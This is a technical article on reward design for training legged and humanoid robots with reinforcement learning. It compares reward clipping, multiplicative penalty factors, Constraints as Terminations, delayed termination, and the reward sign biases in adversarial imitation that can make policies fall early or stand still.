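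A designer can easily test whether the clip is shaping the final behavior by scoring the trained policy on the unclipped reward sum, then continuing training with the clip turned off. If the unclipped score barely changes and the gait looks the same, the clip was only a training aid. If the score rises and the hard impacts disappear, the clip was shaping the final behavior. The robot is unlikely to learn to fall at this stage, provided that the unclipped sum is positive for the gait it starts from.

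### Later code that keeps or drops the clip

Frameworks that descend from legged_gym tend to keep the clip. LeggedGym-Ex, which was still adding features in early 2026, turns on only_positive_rewards by default in its *legged robot config*. MushroomRL's A1 task has no setting to turn the clip off and no termination penalty.

Isaac Lab's H1 task relies on its termination penalty instead. The mean reward of −5.35 in Arm's training log shows that this task doesn't clip the total. If it had clipped each step's total at zero and then subtracted 4 points for the fall, no episode could have scored below −4.

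*Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling* does clip the total, but for a different purpose.

This 2026 paper limits the reward for each step to between −50 and 50. With a step length of 0.02 seconds, the weighted terms would have to add up to −2,500 to reach the lower limit, so the limit does not affect ordinary negative totals. A robot could therefore still gain by falling, and the reward includes a separate penalty of 4 points per fall. The formula divides this penalty by the step length before multiplying the whole sum by the step length, so the penalty, unlike Isaac Lab's, stays at 4 points whatever the control rate.

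*AGILE* (2026), a workflow for training humanoids to walk and handle objects, also seems not to clip the total reward at zero. It reports an "initial negative-reward phase" in training the Unitree G1, although termination penalties alone could produce one. A virtual harness supports the robot through this phase and fades out over the first 2,000 iterations. In a comparison with five random seeds per condition, robots with the harness left the negative phase sooner, reached a higher final reward, and varied less between runs. The harness has an advantage over the clip because it is certain to be gone by the end of training, so the finished policy is optimizing the reward without it.

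*AGILE* also compares a hand-tuned termination penalty with a method that uses the critic's value estimates to set the value of a fall, much as Kobayashi's method does. On a task in which the Booster T1 humanoid has to stand up, the critic-based method had more episodes reach the time limit by the end of training, and its results varied much less across five seeds. It also used the same setting for every task, so, like the clip, it doesn't require a new penalty for each one. The comparison did not include a clipped reward, and there seems to be no published experiment that trains the same robot with and without the clip.

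## Scaling task reward by the penalties: Walk These Ways

With clipping, once a step's total reward has reached zero, further violations don't lower the reward any further. A designer can avoid this by multiplying the task reward by a factor between 0 and 1, set by the penalties, instead of subtracting them. This reduces the task reward but never makes it negative. Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022) trained the small quadruped Mini Cheetah this way in *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*. Margolis and Agrawal (2022) adopted the method in *Walk These Ways* to train a single policy for the Unitree Go1 that can trot, bound, pace or hop on command.

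### The formula and the reasons for it

Ji and colleagues sort their reward terms into two groups. The positive group, r_pos, rewards the robot for following the commanded velocity and turning rate, with up to 3 points for each, plus a little for the timing of its steps. The negative group, r_neg, adds up the penalties for things like slipping feet, body tilt, torque and jerky motion. The reward for the step is

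r = r_pos × exp(0.2 × r_neg).

The exponential equals 1 when there are no penalties and approaches 0 as they grow. Ji and colleagues chose this form to keep the reward positive and discourage the policy from ending episodes early.

Margolis and Agrawal use the same form with a different constant:

r = r_task × exp(0.02 × r_aux).

Walk These Ways multiplies the task reward by a factor that shrinks as the penalties grow, so progress on the task always earns something, and it earns more when the penalties are small. This is meant to keep the penalties from overwhelming the task reward, in which case the robot might abandon its task or learn to end episodes early.

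Since an exponential is always positive, the total has the same sign as the task reward. If the task reward is positive on every step, each additional step the robot stays upright adds to the return, regardless of the penalty weights and the discount factor.

One of Ji and colleagues' "positive" terms can break this guarantee. When the command is to stand still, the step-timing term can subtract up to 0.09 for each foot in the air, or 0.36 for all four. If the robot is also sliding at 2 m/s and spinning at 1.5 radians per second, its tracking rewards total only 0.16, so r_pos is negative. Larger penalties then increase the total reward by bringing it closer to zero. A robot will rarely be in this state, but anyone who copies the formula can avoid the problem by checking that every term outside the exponential is non-negative.

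Ji and colleagues also end the episode and subtract 10 points when any part of the robot except its knees and feet touches the ground. Their trained robot earned an average of 4.72 points per step, so the penalty equals only about two steps of reward. At γ = 0.99, the discounted future reward lost in a fall is about 470 points. The penalty probably matters more early in training. If a flailing robot earns 0.05 points per step, a fall loses only 5 points of future reward, and the penalty raises the total loss to 15.

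### Bad steps and worse ones

The A1 in the previous section earned 1.5 points for perfect tracking and lost 1 for each leg segment that hit something. With Ji and colleagues' constant of 0.2, the three ways of combining these terms give:

| Leg contacts | Plain sum | Clipped at zero | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.23 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.01 |
| 8 | −6.5 | 0 | 0.30 |

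Unlike the clip, the product still gives much more for two contacts than for eight.

This advantage fades when the penalties are very large. If each of Mini Cheetah's 12 joints changes speed by 5 radians per second between steps, the penalty is 6 points and the factor is 0.30. At 10 radians per second, the factor is 0.008, and at 20 it is less than a hundred-millionth. A robot that flails this hard gets almost no extra reward for flailing a little less, much as with the clip.

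Increasing the constant can make this worse. If P is the task reward, N the size of the penalties and c the constant, then the total reward is r = P exp(−cN). One more point of penalty lowers the reward by about cP exp(−cN), which is largest when c = 1/N. If the penalties typically add up to 20, a constant of 0.05 gives the strongest incentive to avoid further violations. At 0.2, the incentive is only a fifth as strong, although the total reward is much lower.

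Multiplication can also favor a few violent steps over many slightly bad ones, because the exponential flattens out. In the previous section, the clip gave the slamming gait, with six contacts on one step in ten, a much higher reward than the dragging gait, with one contact on five steps in ten. With multiplication and a constant of 0.2, slamming still earns more, but only 13.95 to 13.64. At 0.05, dragging earns slightly more, 14.63 to 14.61. The smaller the constant, the closer the exponential is to a straight line, and the less the robot gains by concentrating its violations in a few steps.

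### Penalties become percentages

Suppose the constant is 0.02 and the penalties add up to −20. The factor is exp(−0.4), or about 0.67, so a task reward of 1.0 becomes 0.67, a loss of 0.33. But a task reward of 0.1 becomes 0.067, a loss of only 0.033. The same motion costs the robot ten times less when it is doing badly at its task. The table compares this with subtracting a fixed 0.33:

| Task reward | Fixed penalty of 0.33 | Fixed penalty, clipped at zero | Multiplied by 0.67 |
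|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | −0.23 | 0 | 0.067 |
| 0 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |

In a plain sum, the weights fix an exchange rate between the task and the penalties. If a contact costs 1 point, the robot should accept one whenever it gains more than 1 point of task reward. With multiplication, a small change in the motion changes the reward by

Δr = exp(−cN) × (ΔP − cP ΔN).

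The exponential in front is always positive, so the change increases the total reward when ΔP/P is greater than cΔN. The effect of extra penalty therefore depends on the percentage gain in task reward. In the example, adding 20 points of penalty increases the total reward if the task reward rises by more than 49 percent. That requires a gain of more than 0.49 if the task reward starts at 1.0, but only 0.049 if it starts at 0.1.

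Because the task reward is multiplied by the penalty term, doubling all the task weights doubles every reward and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, unless there is a separate termination penalty. In a plain sum, the same change would make the robot follow its commands more closely but move less smoothly. To shift that balance in a product, the designer has to change the constant, the penalty weights or the shape of the task reward.

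The robot can also gain by saving its violent movements for moments when it is tracking badly. Suppose two steps have task rewards of 1.0 and 0.1, and the robot has to make one violent movement that multiplies that step's reward by 0.67. If it moves violently on the good step, it earns 0.67 + 0.1 = 0.77. If it waits for the bad step, it earns 1.0 + 0.067 = 1.07. If the penalty were added to the task reward instead, the total would be the same either way.

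The faster the task reward falls with error, the more the penalties shrink. After a sideways push of 1 m/s, Ji and colleagues' velocity reward drops from 3 to 1.1. If the robot still turns as commanded, its task reward drops from 6 to 4.1, and a given violation subtracts 32 percent less reward than before the push. With legged_gym's narrower velocity term, the task reward would drop from 1.5 to 0.52, and the violation would subtract 65 percent less.

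Penalties that fade like this may suit preferences about style. A robot that can't yet climb a stair can scramble up it while losing little reward, and the pressure to move smoothly grows as it gets better at climbing. Fading is a poor fit for penalties that protect the hardware, because a robot that has just slipped is likely to overload its motors while its poor tracking weakens the penalty. The designer can add such penalties separately instead of including them in the product, at the risk of making the total negative again, or add a constant m to the task reward before multiplying. A violation then always reduces the reward by at least as much as it would have at a task reward of m without the constant, but the constant also works as an alive bonus that a robot can collect by standing still.

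The penalties' influence fades less if every robot is doing badly at once. PPO code often applies normalization that can keep the updates about as large as before, even if all the rewards in a batch are ten times smaller. The penalties lose influence mainly on steps that share a batch with much more successful ones.

### The constant in Walk These Ways

The constant of 0.02 is hard to reconcile with the penalty weights that Margolis and Agrawal list. Each thigh or calf contact has a weight of −0.02, so it would take 1,000 contacts in one time step to reach the −20 in the example through contacts alone. By the printed formula, one contact reduces the reward by 0.04 percent. The footfall-timing terms have weights of −0.08 per foot, so a robot that ignored the commanded gait with all four feet would lose only about 0.6 percent of its reward.

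The trained robots behaved as if the penalties counted for much more than they do in the printed formula. On flat ground, a policy trained without the gait terms earned 96 percent of the maximum reward for velocity tracking, while the policy trained with them earned 95 percent when trotting and 88 percent when bounding. A robot that maximized the printed formula would have little reason to give up 8 percentage points of tracking reward to avoid a 0.6 percent loss.

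A likely explanation is that the training code divides the penalties by 0.02 instead of multiplying by it. Several of the paper's weights equal legged_gym's weights for the A1 multiplied by the step length, 0.02 seconds. For example, −1 per contact becomes −0.02, and 0.5 for tracking the turning rate becomes 0.01. Dividing the penalties by 0.02 would undo this scaling, and one contact would then reduce the reward by 63 percent.

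Multiplying every weight by the step length, 0.02, doesn't change which policy is best if the reward is a plain sum, but it does if the penalties are inside an exponential. Anyone who reuses the formula therefore has to know whether the penalty weights already include the step length. Changing the control rate can alter the objective for the same reason.

### Standing still can still pay

Multiplication removes the incentive to fall early, but a robot can still avoid its task by standing still. Suppose Mini Cheetah is commanded to run straight ahead at 3 m/s. If it stands still, it earns almost nothing for velocity but the full 3 points for not turning, with hardly any penalties. A clumsy run might earn 5 points before penalties. Running then scores higher than standing only if 5 exp(−0.2N) is greater than 3, so the penalties N must total less than about 2.6 points. The penalty for the 5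 rad/s change in joint speeds in the earlier example would alone exceed that.

Multiplying the task terms together too would lower the risk, because failing at one would then reduce the reward for the others. Adding them lets the robot keep the full reward for whichever part of the command is easy.

In *Curriculum-Based Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping*, Atanassov, Ding and colleagues (2024) multiplied their positive rewards by a penalty factor to keep a Go1 from standing instead of jumping. Simply adding the penalties to the rewards could favor standing, because standing minimizes the penalties for energy and joint acceleration. Multiplication does not remove the small positive rewards that the robot could also collect while standing, so they started training episodes at random heights with random upward velocities. The robot then received the larger rewards for being in the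 air before it knew how to take off. The trained policy jumped 90 centimeters forward on the physical robot.

### Later versions and missing comparisons

Bussola, Focchi and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Reinforcement Learning for Omnidirectional 3D Jumping in Quadruped Robots*, used a reward formula that they credit to Atanassov and colleagues, in which the sum of the penalties is squared:

R = R_landing × exp(−(sum of penalties)²).

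Because the penalty sum is squared, small violations barely reduce the landing reward and large ones remove most of it. A sum of 0.1 leaves 99 percent of the reward, a sum of 1 leaves 37 percent, and a sum of 2 leaves less than 2 percent. The policy chooses the whole jump as a single action and every episode runs for a fixed time, so the robot could not have avoided penalties by ending an episode early, even if the reward had been a plain sum of its terms. Bussola and colleagues wanted a reward that stayed positive and informative throughout training.

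In their training run, the penalties fell to a small value within about 250 updates, while the total reward took about 2,000 to level off. The robot therefore learned to avoid most violations well before it finished learning to land accurately. This is consistent with the fading effect, because even a poor jump earns some landing reward, and cutting the penalty sum from 2 to 1 multiplies that reward by 20.

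*ExtremControl* (2026), a system for controlling a humanoid remotely with little delay, puts the tracking errors inside the exponential as well. Every term is negative, and the reward is the exponential of their weighted sum, so it lies between 0 and 1. On any single step, the terms again trade off at fixed rates, as in a plain sum, because a motion with a higher sum always has a higher exponential. *ExtremControl* states that this form preserves the gradient of the reward with respect to each term, but it preserves only the ratios between the gradients. Their size is proportional to the total reward, so at a total of 0.01, each term has only a hundredth of the effect it has near 1.

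*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) also requires every reward term to be non-negative, but gives each regularizer its own decaying exponential. If the designer adds these terms to the task reward, a robot that does nothing can earn their full value. Multiplying the task reward by them instead would limit the robot's total according to how much task reward it earned.

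None of these projects reports training the same robot with the penalties multiplied in one run and added in another. Ji and colleagues removed parts of their state estimator, a network that infers quantities such as the robot's velocity, but kept the reward formula. Margolis and Agrawal also kept the multiplication when they trained a policy without gait terms. Mini Cheetah reached 3.75 m/s outdoors, so the formula can produce a fast gait on a physical robot, but it is unclear how well a plain sum with a well-chosen alive bonus would have done.

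## Termination used as the penalty: Constraints as Terminations

The fixes so far try to keep a robot from gaining reward by ending its episode, whereas Constraints as Terminations (CaT) uses termination as a penalty. When a motor exceeds its torque limit, for example, the training code reduces all of the robot's future reward by a fraction δ, as if the episode had ended with probability δ. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) used this method to replace the usual long list of penalty terms for Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. It discourages violations only if the robot's expected future reward is positive, because shrinking a negative future reward raises the robot's return.

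### From a violation to a probability

Each constraint is a function that becomes positive when the robot exceeds a limit. For torque, it is |τ| − 3, because Solo-12's motors should stay below 3 newton-meters. The code turns the violations at each step into one probability:

δ = the largest value of pᵢ × min(cᵢ/mᵢ, 1) over all constraints i

Here cᵢ is the size of the violation, or zero if there is none. The scale mᵢ is a moving average of the largest violation in each recent batch of training data, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability the constraint can produce. If a motor exceeds its limit by 0.5 Nm when m is 2 Nm and p is 0.2, δ is 0.05.

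Hard constraints have a p of 1. For soft ones, p rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot can explore before the limits tighten. Solo-12 had more than 60 constraints in total, because each joint and foot had its own. The main ones were:

| Quantity | Limit | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Knee or body collisions | None allowed | Hard |
| Contact force on a foot | 50 N | Hard |
| Joint torque | 3 Nm | Soft |
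| Joint speed | 16 rad/s | Soft |
| Joint acceleration | 800 rad/s² | Soft |
| Body tilt, on flat ground | 0.1 radians | Soft |
| Time in the air for each foot, on flat ground | At least 0.25 s | Soft |

With these limits in place, the reward only has to describe the task, which is to follow a commanded velocity and turning rate.

Taking the largest value keeps δ from building up across constraints. If 60 constraints each ended the episode independently with probability 0.05, the combined probability would be 0.95. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies CaT to spacecraft, notes that a designer can therefore add constraints without retuning the others. But only the worst violation counts, as *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* points out. If excess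 torque already sets δ to 0.2, a second violation that would set it to 0.15 on its own adds no penalty.

The scale m falls as the robot improves. Once m has dropped from 2 Nm to 0.5 Nm, the same 0.5 Nm of excess torque gives a δ of 0.2 instead of 0.05. This tightens the constraint automatically, but it also changes the objective during training, as Kobayashi's critic-based penalty did.

The scale also means that violating a hard constraint doesn't always eliminate all later reward, although the lunar paper says it does. By the formula, a yes-or-no violation such as a collision eliminates it, but a foot force 10 N over its limit gives a δ of only 0.25 if m is 40 N.

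### The price of a violation

Without a violation, the value of a state is V = r + γV′, where V′ is the value of the next state. With a violation, the robot keeps that future with probability 1 − δ and otherwise gets the zero that follows any termination:

V = r + γ[(1 − δ)V′ + δ × 0] = r + γ(1 − δ)V′.

The violation therefore changes the value by −γδV′. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Value of the next state, V′ | Effect of the violation |
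|---|---|
| 100 | −9.9 |
| 10 | −0.99 |
| 0 | 0 |
| −1 | +0.099 |

The last row shows the incentive to fall in a new form. The clumsy robot in the first section lost 0.01 on every step, so staying up was worth −1.0. If it violates a constraint on every step with δ = 0.1, then V = −0.01 + 0.99 × 0.9 × V, which gives about −0.09. The robot avoids more than 90 percent of its losses without falling over, and larger violations would reduce them further.

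The actual algorithm also multiplies the current reward by 1 − δ, so its value is (1 − δ)(r + γV′), or about −0.08 in this example. (One sentence in the paper describes multiplying rewards by δ, which would reward the robot only during violations, but the algorithm listing is correct.) PPO needs only a few changed lines to scale the rewards and replace the end-of-episode flag, normally 0 or 1, with δ. The code doesn't reset the robot, so the learner can still collect data on how to recover from a violation.

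For a robot that earns a steady positive reward, the penalty can be expressed as lost walking time. Its value at γ = 0.99 is 100 steps' worth of reward, so with a single violation at a δ of 0.25 it loses 25 steps' worth, or half a second of walking at 50 steps per second. At γ = 0.999, it loses five seconds' worth for the same violation. A small violation can still be worthwhile, because with a δ of 0.001 the robot loses only a tenth of a step's reward at γ = 0.99.

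An ordinary penalty has a fixed weight, while CaT's penalty is proportional to the future reward the robot can expect. Doubling the task reward doubles the penalty, so the designer doesn't have to adjust the constraints to match. The multiplied rewards in the previous section also turned penalties into percentages, but of the current step's reward, so violations just after a slip were penalized only lightly. Under CaT, a robot that slips but will soon be walking again still loses nearly the full amount for overloading its motors, while one that is about to fall anyway loses little.

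### Keeping future rewards positive

Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. This is true of the exponential rewards commonly used for velocity tracking, once constraints replace the penalties. They treat the assumption as harmless for other rewards with a lower limit, since a designer can add a constant to make them nonnegative.

Adding a constant fixes the sign of the reward, but the constant is an alive bonus, which the robot can lose by breaking a constraint as well as by falling. A bonus of b per step increases the penalty for a violation by up to γδb/(1 − γ).

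In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) needed a constant survival bonus when they trained Solo-12 to climb, leap and crawl. Their reward was the robot's speed in the commanded direction, capped at the commanded speed, so it was negative when the robot moved backward. They added 0.5 per step and set any total that was still negative to zero, which happened only when the robot moved backward faster than 0.5 m/s. Torque and collisions were constraints, not reward terms, so this clipping could not hide them the way it can in legged_gym.

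The bonus can still lead a robot to stand still instead of walking. In the earlier model, walking had to earn an extra reward of more than cγh/(1 − γ) per step to beat standing, where c was the bonus and h the probability of a fall. A probability δ of losing all future reward has the same effect as h. With a bonus of 0.5 and γ = 0.99, a gait has to exceed about 0.5 m/s to beat standing if δ is 0.01 on every step, and about 2.5 m/s if δ is 0.05. This assumes that standing breaks no constraint.

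Extreme violations caused another problem because the scale m depends on the largest violation in a batch. One wild motion can therefore greatly lower the termination probability for every ordinary violation. *SoloParkour* takes the square root of each violation first, so a violation one hundredth as large as m produces a tenth of the maximum probability instead of a hundredth.

### Results on Solo-12

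In the original CaT study, Chane-Sane and colleagues first compared four methods on flat ground in simulation, with four training runs each:

| Method | Total reward | Time with any joint over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|
| CaT | 683 | 0.5% |
| N-P3O, which adds constraint penalties to PPO's loss | 593 | 8% |
| CaT with every constraint hard | 0 | Not applicable |
| Full termination after any violation | 0 | Not applicable |

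The two zeros probably come from the start of training, when a robot is nearly always violating some constraint. If δ is 1, the algorithm cancels both current and future rewards, so the robot earns nothing whatever it does. Small probabilities avoid this because a robot that breaks a constraint slightly less than before earns slightly more.

The team reproduced N-P3O, an existing method, and used rewards for two of the constraints because N-P3O had trouble learning otherwise. The study doesn't include a policy trained with ordinary penalty weights, so it doesn't show how much better CaT is than well-tuned penalties.

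Constraints as Terminations then tested policies on a physical Solo-12 robot, using stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as the robot's body. Each version had four policies, and each policy attempted each obstacle ten times.

| Version | Success on stairs, sideways | Success on platform | Average success, all obstacles | Time over the torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity tracking as a reward | 42.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
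| Velocity tracking as a constraint | 85% | 85% | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style constraints active on all terrain | 40% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |

The last version did badly because a robot can't climb onto a platform with its body level. When a task forces the robot to violate a constraint, it loses reward however well it moves.

When tracking was a reward, the robot often would not walk over the stairs sideways. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that making tracking a constraint encouraged it to explore riskier behavior. The inequality provides a more specific explanation. If the robot can stand in front of the stairs without breaking a constraint, it keeps whatever reward it can earn there, while climbing puts that reward at risk. Once tracking is a constraint, with a tolerance of 0.2 m/s, standing still when commanded to move is a violation, so it is no longer a safe alternative to climbing.

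The *SoloParkour* policies also worked on the physical robot. They succeeded in 85 percent of trials, which included climbing a 40-centimeter step, one and a half times the robot's height. In simulation, torque violations stayed below 4 percent on most levels. But the physical robot probably drew more current than its batteries allowed and damaged some of them. Battery current was not one of the constraints, so training did not penalize the policies for exceeding the limit.

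### A spacecraft that would not dock

*SCoCaT* (Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues, 2026) found a much stronger form of this timidity in spacecraft docking. The simulated vehicle had to reach a target and stay there, while a constraint limited its speed to 0.05 m/s within half a meter of the target. With CaT, the vehicle complied with its constraints 99.4 percent of the time, but it hovered just outside the target and spent a meaningful part of the episode at the target in only 0.4 percent of episodes.

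Arora and colleagues' reward near the target was 99 percent as large as at the target, so without constraints, docking was slightly better than hovering. But a single violation on the way in outweighs that 1 percent gain if its δ is more than about 0.01. They calculate that if the vehicle violated the speed limit with a δ of 0.3 on every step at the target, being there would be worth only 2.3 percent as much as without violations. This is a worst case, since a vehicle that has come to rest no longer breaks the speed limit.

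A second critic fixed the problem. It learns to predict time spent successfully at the target and ignores the constraint terminations, and the learner adds its signal to the usual one. Compliance fell slightly, to 98.8 percent, and the vehicle stayed at the target for a meaningful time in essentially every episode. Adding a success bonus to the ordinary reward instead of using a second critic raised docking-speed violations from 0.1 to 3.7 percent of steps.

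Arora and colleagues write that walking robots that follow a velocity command do not show this failure, because they have no final position to avoid. Solo-12 would not climb stairs sideways, which suggests that a milder version can occur whenever the next part of the route is riskier than staying put.

### The humanoid version

Later papers, including *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), use CaT on legged robots that also handle objects. *Learning Humanoid Loco-manipulation with Constraints as Terminations*, by Leziart, Morisawa and Kanehiro, applies it to the Unitree H1 humanoid, so far only in simulation. Training places hard constraints on the H1's joint angles and soft ones on other quantities, including torque, joint speed, step timing and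 how high it lifts its feet. The constraints on foot height and tilt are off for the first 20 percent of training and reach full strength at 70 percent.

Unlike the Solo-12 setup, this one keeps a penalty in the reward. Perfect velocity tracking earns 1.5 per step, and the penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared torques, weighted to be about a tenth as large as the tracking reward. If the penalty is normally 0.15, a robot that tracks badly and earns only 0.3 needs torques just 1.4 times the normal level to bring its total reward to zero, and higher torques make it negative. If the reward stays negative, the robot's future value becomes negative too, and the torque constraint starts to reward the excess torque that the penalty is meant to discourage.

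Leziart and colleagues describe no clip or alive bonus to prevent this. All their variants still learned to balance and walk, so the problem was either absent or temporary.

They also compared training features, with five runs each. Giving the critic simulation-only information, such as contact forces and foot height, produced the highest reward and the least variation between runs. A good critic may matter especially in CaT because the penalty for a violation is a share of the value the critic estimates. When the foot constraints took effect, most variants lost reward, but the two whose critics had better information adapted as they trained.

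In a second task, the H1 picks up a box, turns around and carries it to another pillar. The main reward is 2 minus the distance in meters from the box to its target. That distance stays within about 1.6 meters during training, so this term is always positive. Using the negative distance as the reward would rank box positions the same way on any single step, but every constraint violation would then spare the robot some of the negative reward still to come.

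### A slow end for a falling robot

*Light-Loco-Parkour* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses random termination to give a humanoid time to recover. The robot walks, climbs and vaults over obstacles with a policy that runs 50 times per second. When its body tilts more than 63 degrees from upright, the episode ends with probability 0.01 at each step instead of immediately. Unlike in CaT, the simulator actually ends the episode and resets the robot.

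The average wait before termination is 100 steps, or two seconds. A robot that needs one second to get upright has a 61 percent chance of doing so before the episode ends. With immediate termination, the training data would never include a recovery from that far over.

The delay can also change whether the robot benefits from falling. Suppose a tilted robot can't recover and loses 1 point per step. Immediate termination would stop the losses, but with the delay and a γ of 0.99, its expected loss is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 points. The delay therefore penalizes falling as long as the reward for lying down is negative. If that reward is positive, the delay rewards the robot for staying down.

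The rewards that Chen and colleagues list can add up to a positive or a negative total. The positive terms add up to at most 6.6, and one joint pushing toward its limit subtracts 10. But a robot commanded to stand still could lie motionless and receive up to 4 for matching zero velocity, minus 2 for each body part touching something, not counting the feet.

A separate rule limits both effects. Torso contact ends the episode immediately, except in a random 10 percent of the simulated environments. A robot that is losing reward can therefore still avoid further losses by landing on its chest.

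## The same bias without hand-written penalties: learned rewards in imitation

Most of the rewards so far contained penalties that a designer wrote and weighted by hand. In adversarial imitation, the designer instead supplies recordings of an expert, and a neural network produces the reward. A robot trained this way can still learn to fall.

The network is a classifier called the discriminator. It takes a state and an action and outputs D, the probability that they came from the expert rather than the learner. Training alternates between improving the discriminator and improving the policy, which earns more reward when D is higher. The best-known method of this kind is GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016.

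### How the formula fixes the sign

A formula has to turn D into a reward, and researchers commonly use one of three:

| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | Never negative |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | Never positive |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | Either |

All three increase with D, so they all reward acting like the expert if every episode has the same length. But if a fall ends the episode, the remaining steps earn zero reward. Each extra step upright then adds to the return under −log(1 − D), even if it looks nothing like the expert, and subtracts from it under log D. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, call these effects survival bias and termination bias, and call log D − log(1 − D) a neutral reward because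 it can have either sign.

The reward log D penalizes even perfect imitation. If the discriminator can't distinguish the learner from the expert, D is 0.5 on every step, and staying up forever returns −69 at γ = 0.99. A ten-step fall with D at only 0.01 on each step returns −44, which is better than walking exactly like the expert. Walking would be better only if D stayed below about 0.0007 throughout the fall.

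(Some papers, including the original GAIL paper, define D as the probability that the behavior is not the expert's, as Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* Copying a formula from one paper to another can therefore reward the wrong behavior.)

### Good scores without a single demonstration

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, tested the effect of the reward's sign alone. They replaced the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5 and trained the one-legged Hopper with −log(1 − D), so the reward was a constant alive bonus of 0.69 per step. Hopper scored around 1,000 points on the benchmark's own reward, about a third of the expert's score and more than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A Hopper that stands still for a full episode also scores about 1,000, so the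 trained one may not have learned to hop.

Jena and colleagues ran the opposite test in a small grid world called Empty, where the episode ends when the agent reaches a goal square. They fixed D at 0.5 and used log D as the reward, which gave a constant −0.69 per step. The agent reached the goal in every test episode, because that was the only way to stop the negative rewards.

The sign of a constant reward and the zero reward after termination were enough to determine each agent's behavior. Neither agent had any information about the expert, and neither reward contained a badly weighted penalty.

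This makes it hard to tell whether an imitation algorithm has learned anything from its demonstrations. *DERAIL* warns that scores can be misleadingly high when an algorithm's bias happens to match the task. Its paired tasks described in our first section, EarlyTerm+ (+1 per step) and EarlyTerm− (−1 per step), expose such a bias.

*DERAIL* tested three implementations of GAIL, with 15 runs each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the reverse. Depending on the implementation, GAIL could therefore train a robot to fall or to stay upright.

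An algorithm that learned its reward by comparing segments of behavior ranged from random to expert performance on both tasks. It compared segments of equal length and ignored whether they ended the episode. Since every step in these tasks earns the same reward, the comparisons contained no information, and the learned reward kept its random initial values.

One response is to avoid episodes of varying length. The documentation for imitation, an open-source library of these algorithms, has a warning headed "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful", and the library's paper, *imitation* (2022), notes that such environments have confounded earlier evaluations. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) ran every MuJoCo episode for 1,000 steps, but they didn't fix the episode length for a set of simple arcade games because doing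 so made performance significantly worse. Fixed-length episodes also bring back the problem that early termination was meant to solve, since a fallen robot spends the rest of the episode on the ground.

### When a positive reward prevents the robot from finishing

A reward that is never negative suits walking, where the episode should continue, but works badly when success ends the episode. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a three-state example in which the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while a learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing.

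The best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for the step from state 1 to state 2, because that step makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the learner's. It outputs 2/3 for the final step, which makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the learner's, and 0 for the step back. With −log(1 − D), the rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 1.78. The detour has a higher return, 2.44, because the learner collects the 0.69 twice.

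The same thing happened with a simulated robot arm that had to either reach a block as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. With the reward −log(1 − D) and a value of zero after termination, the arm completely failed to imitate 600 human demonstrations.

### Learning what comes after the end

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution is to learn the reward for what follows a termination instead of assuming it is zero. When an episode terminates, their code adds a step into an artificial absorbing state, which then leads only to itself. An extra input to the discriminator is 1 in this state and 0 everywhere else, and all the other inputs are 0. The code does this for both the expert's episodes and the learner's, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert's episodes end this way. The return from the last step becomes

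r(last step) + γr(absorbing) + γ²r(absorbing) + …

A clumsy walker with D = 0.1 on every step loses 2.2 per step under the neutral reward, so staying up is worth −220. A single-step fall is worth only −2.2 if zeros follow it. If the rewards after the fall are computed from D instead, they should also be low, because an expert that never falls never enters the absorbing state. If D is 0.1 there, falling is worth −220 too, and the robot no longer gains by it. In a task that the expert finishes, the expert does enter the absorbing state, so D there is higher and ending the episode can increase the total reward.

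The sum has a simple formula, r(last step) + γr(absorbing)/(1 − γ), but Kostrikov and colleagues found training much less stable when they used it directly, so they let the critic learn the value of the absorbing state step by step. With this change, the robot arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations.

Their full algorithm also beat GAIL on the MuJoCo robots within a million steps. But it reused old training data and GAIL didn't, so the comparison doesn't show how much the absorbing state contributed.

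Orsini and colleagues provide better evidence, having trained more than 500,000 agents. In five of their ten tasks, four with MuJoCo robots that could fall and one with a robot hand that could drop a pen, longer episodes went with better behavior. Without an absorbing state, −log(1 − D) did much better on these tasks than the other formulas. The researchers concluded that the bias, rather than imitation, was driving much of the learning. With an absorbing state, the value after a fall is no longer fixed at zero, and the advantage disappeared. The neutral reward then did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained policy, and log D, the formula that otherwise favors falling most strongly, was only marginally worse.

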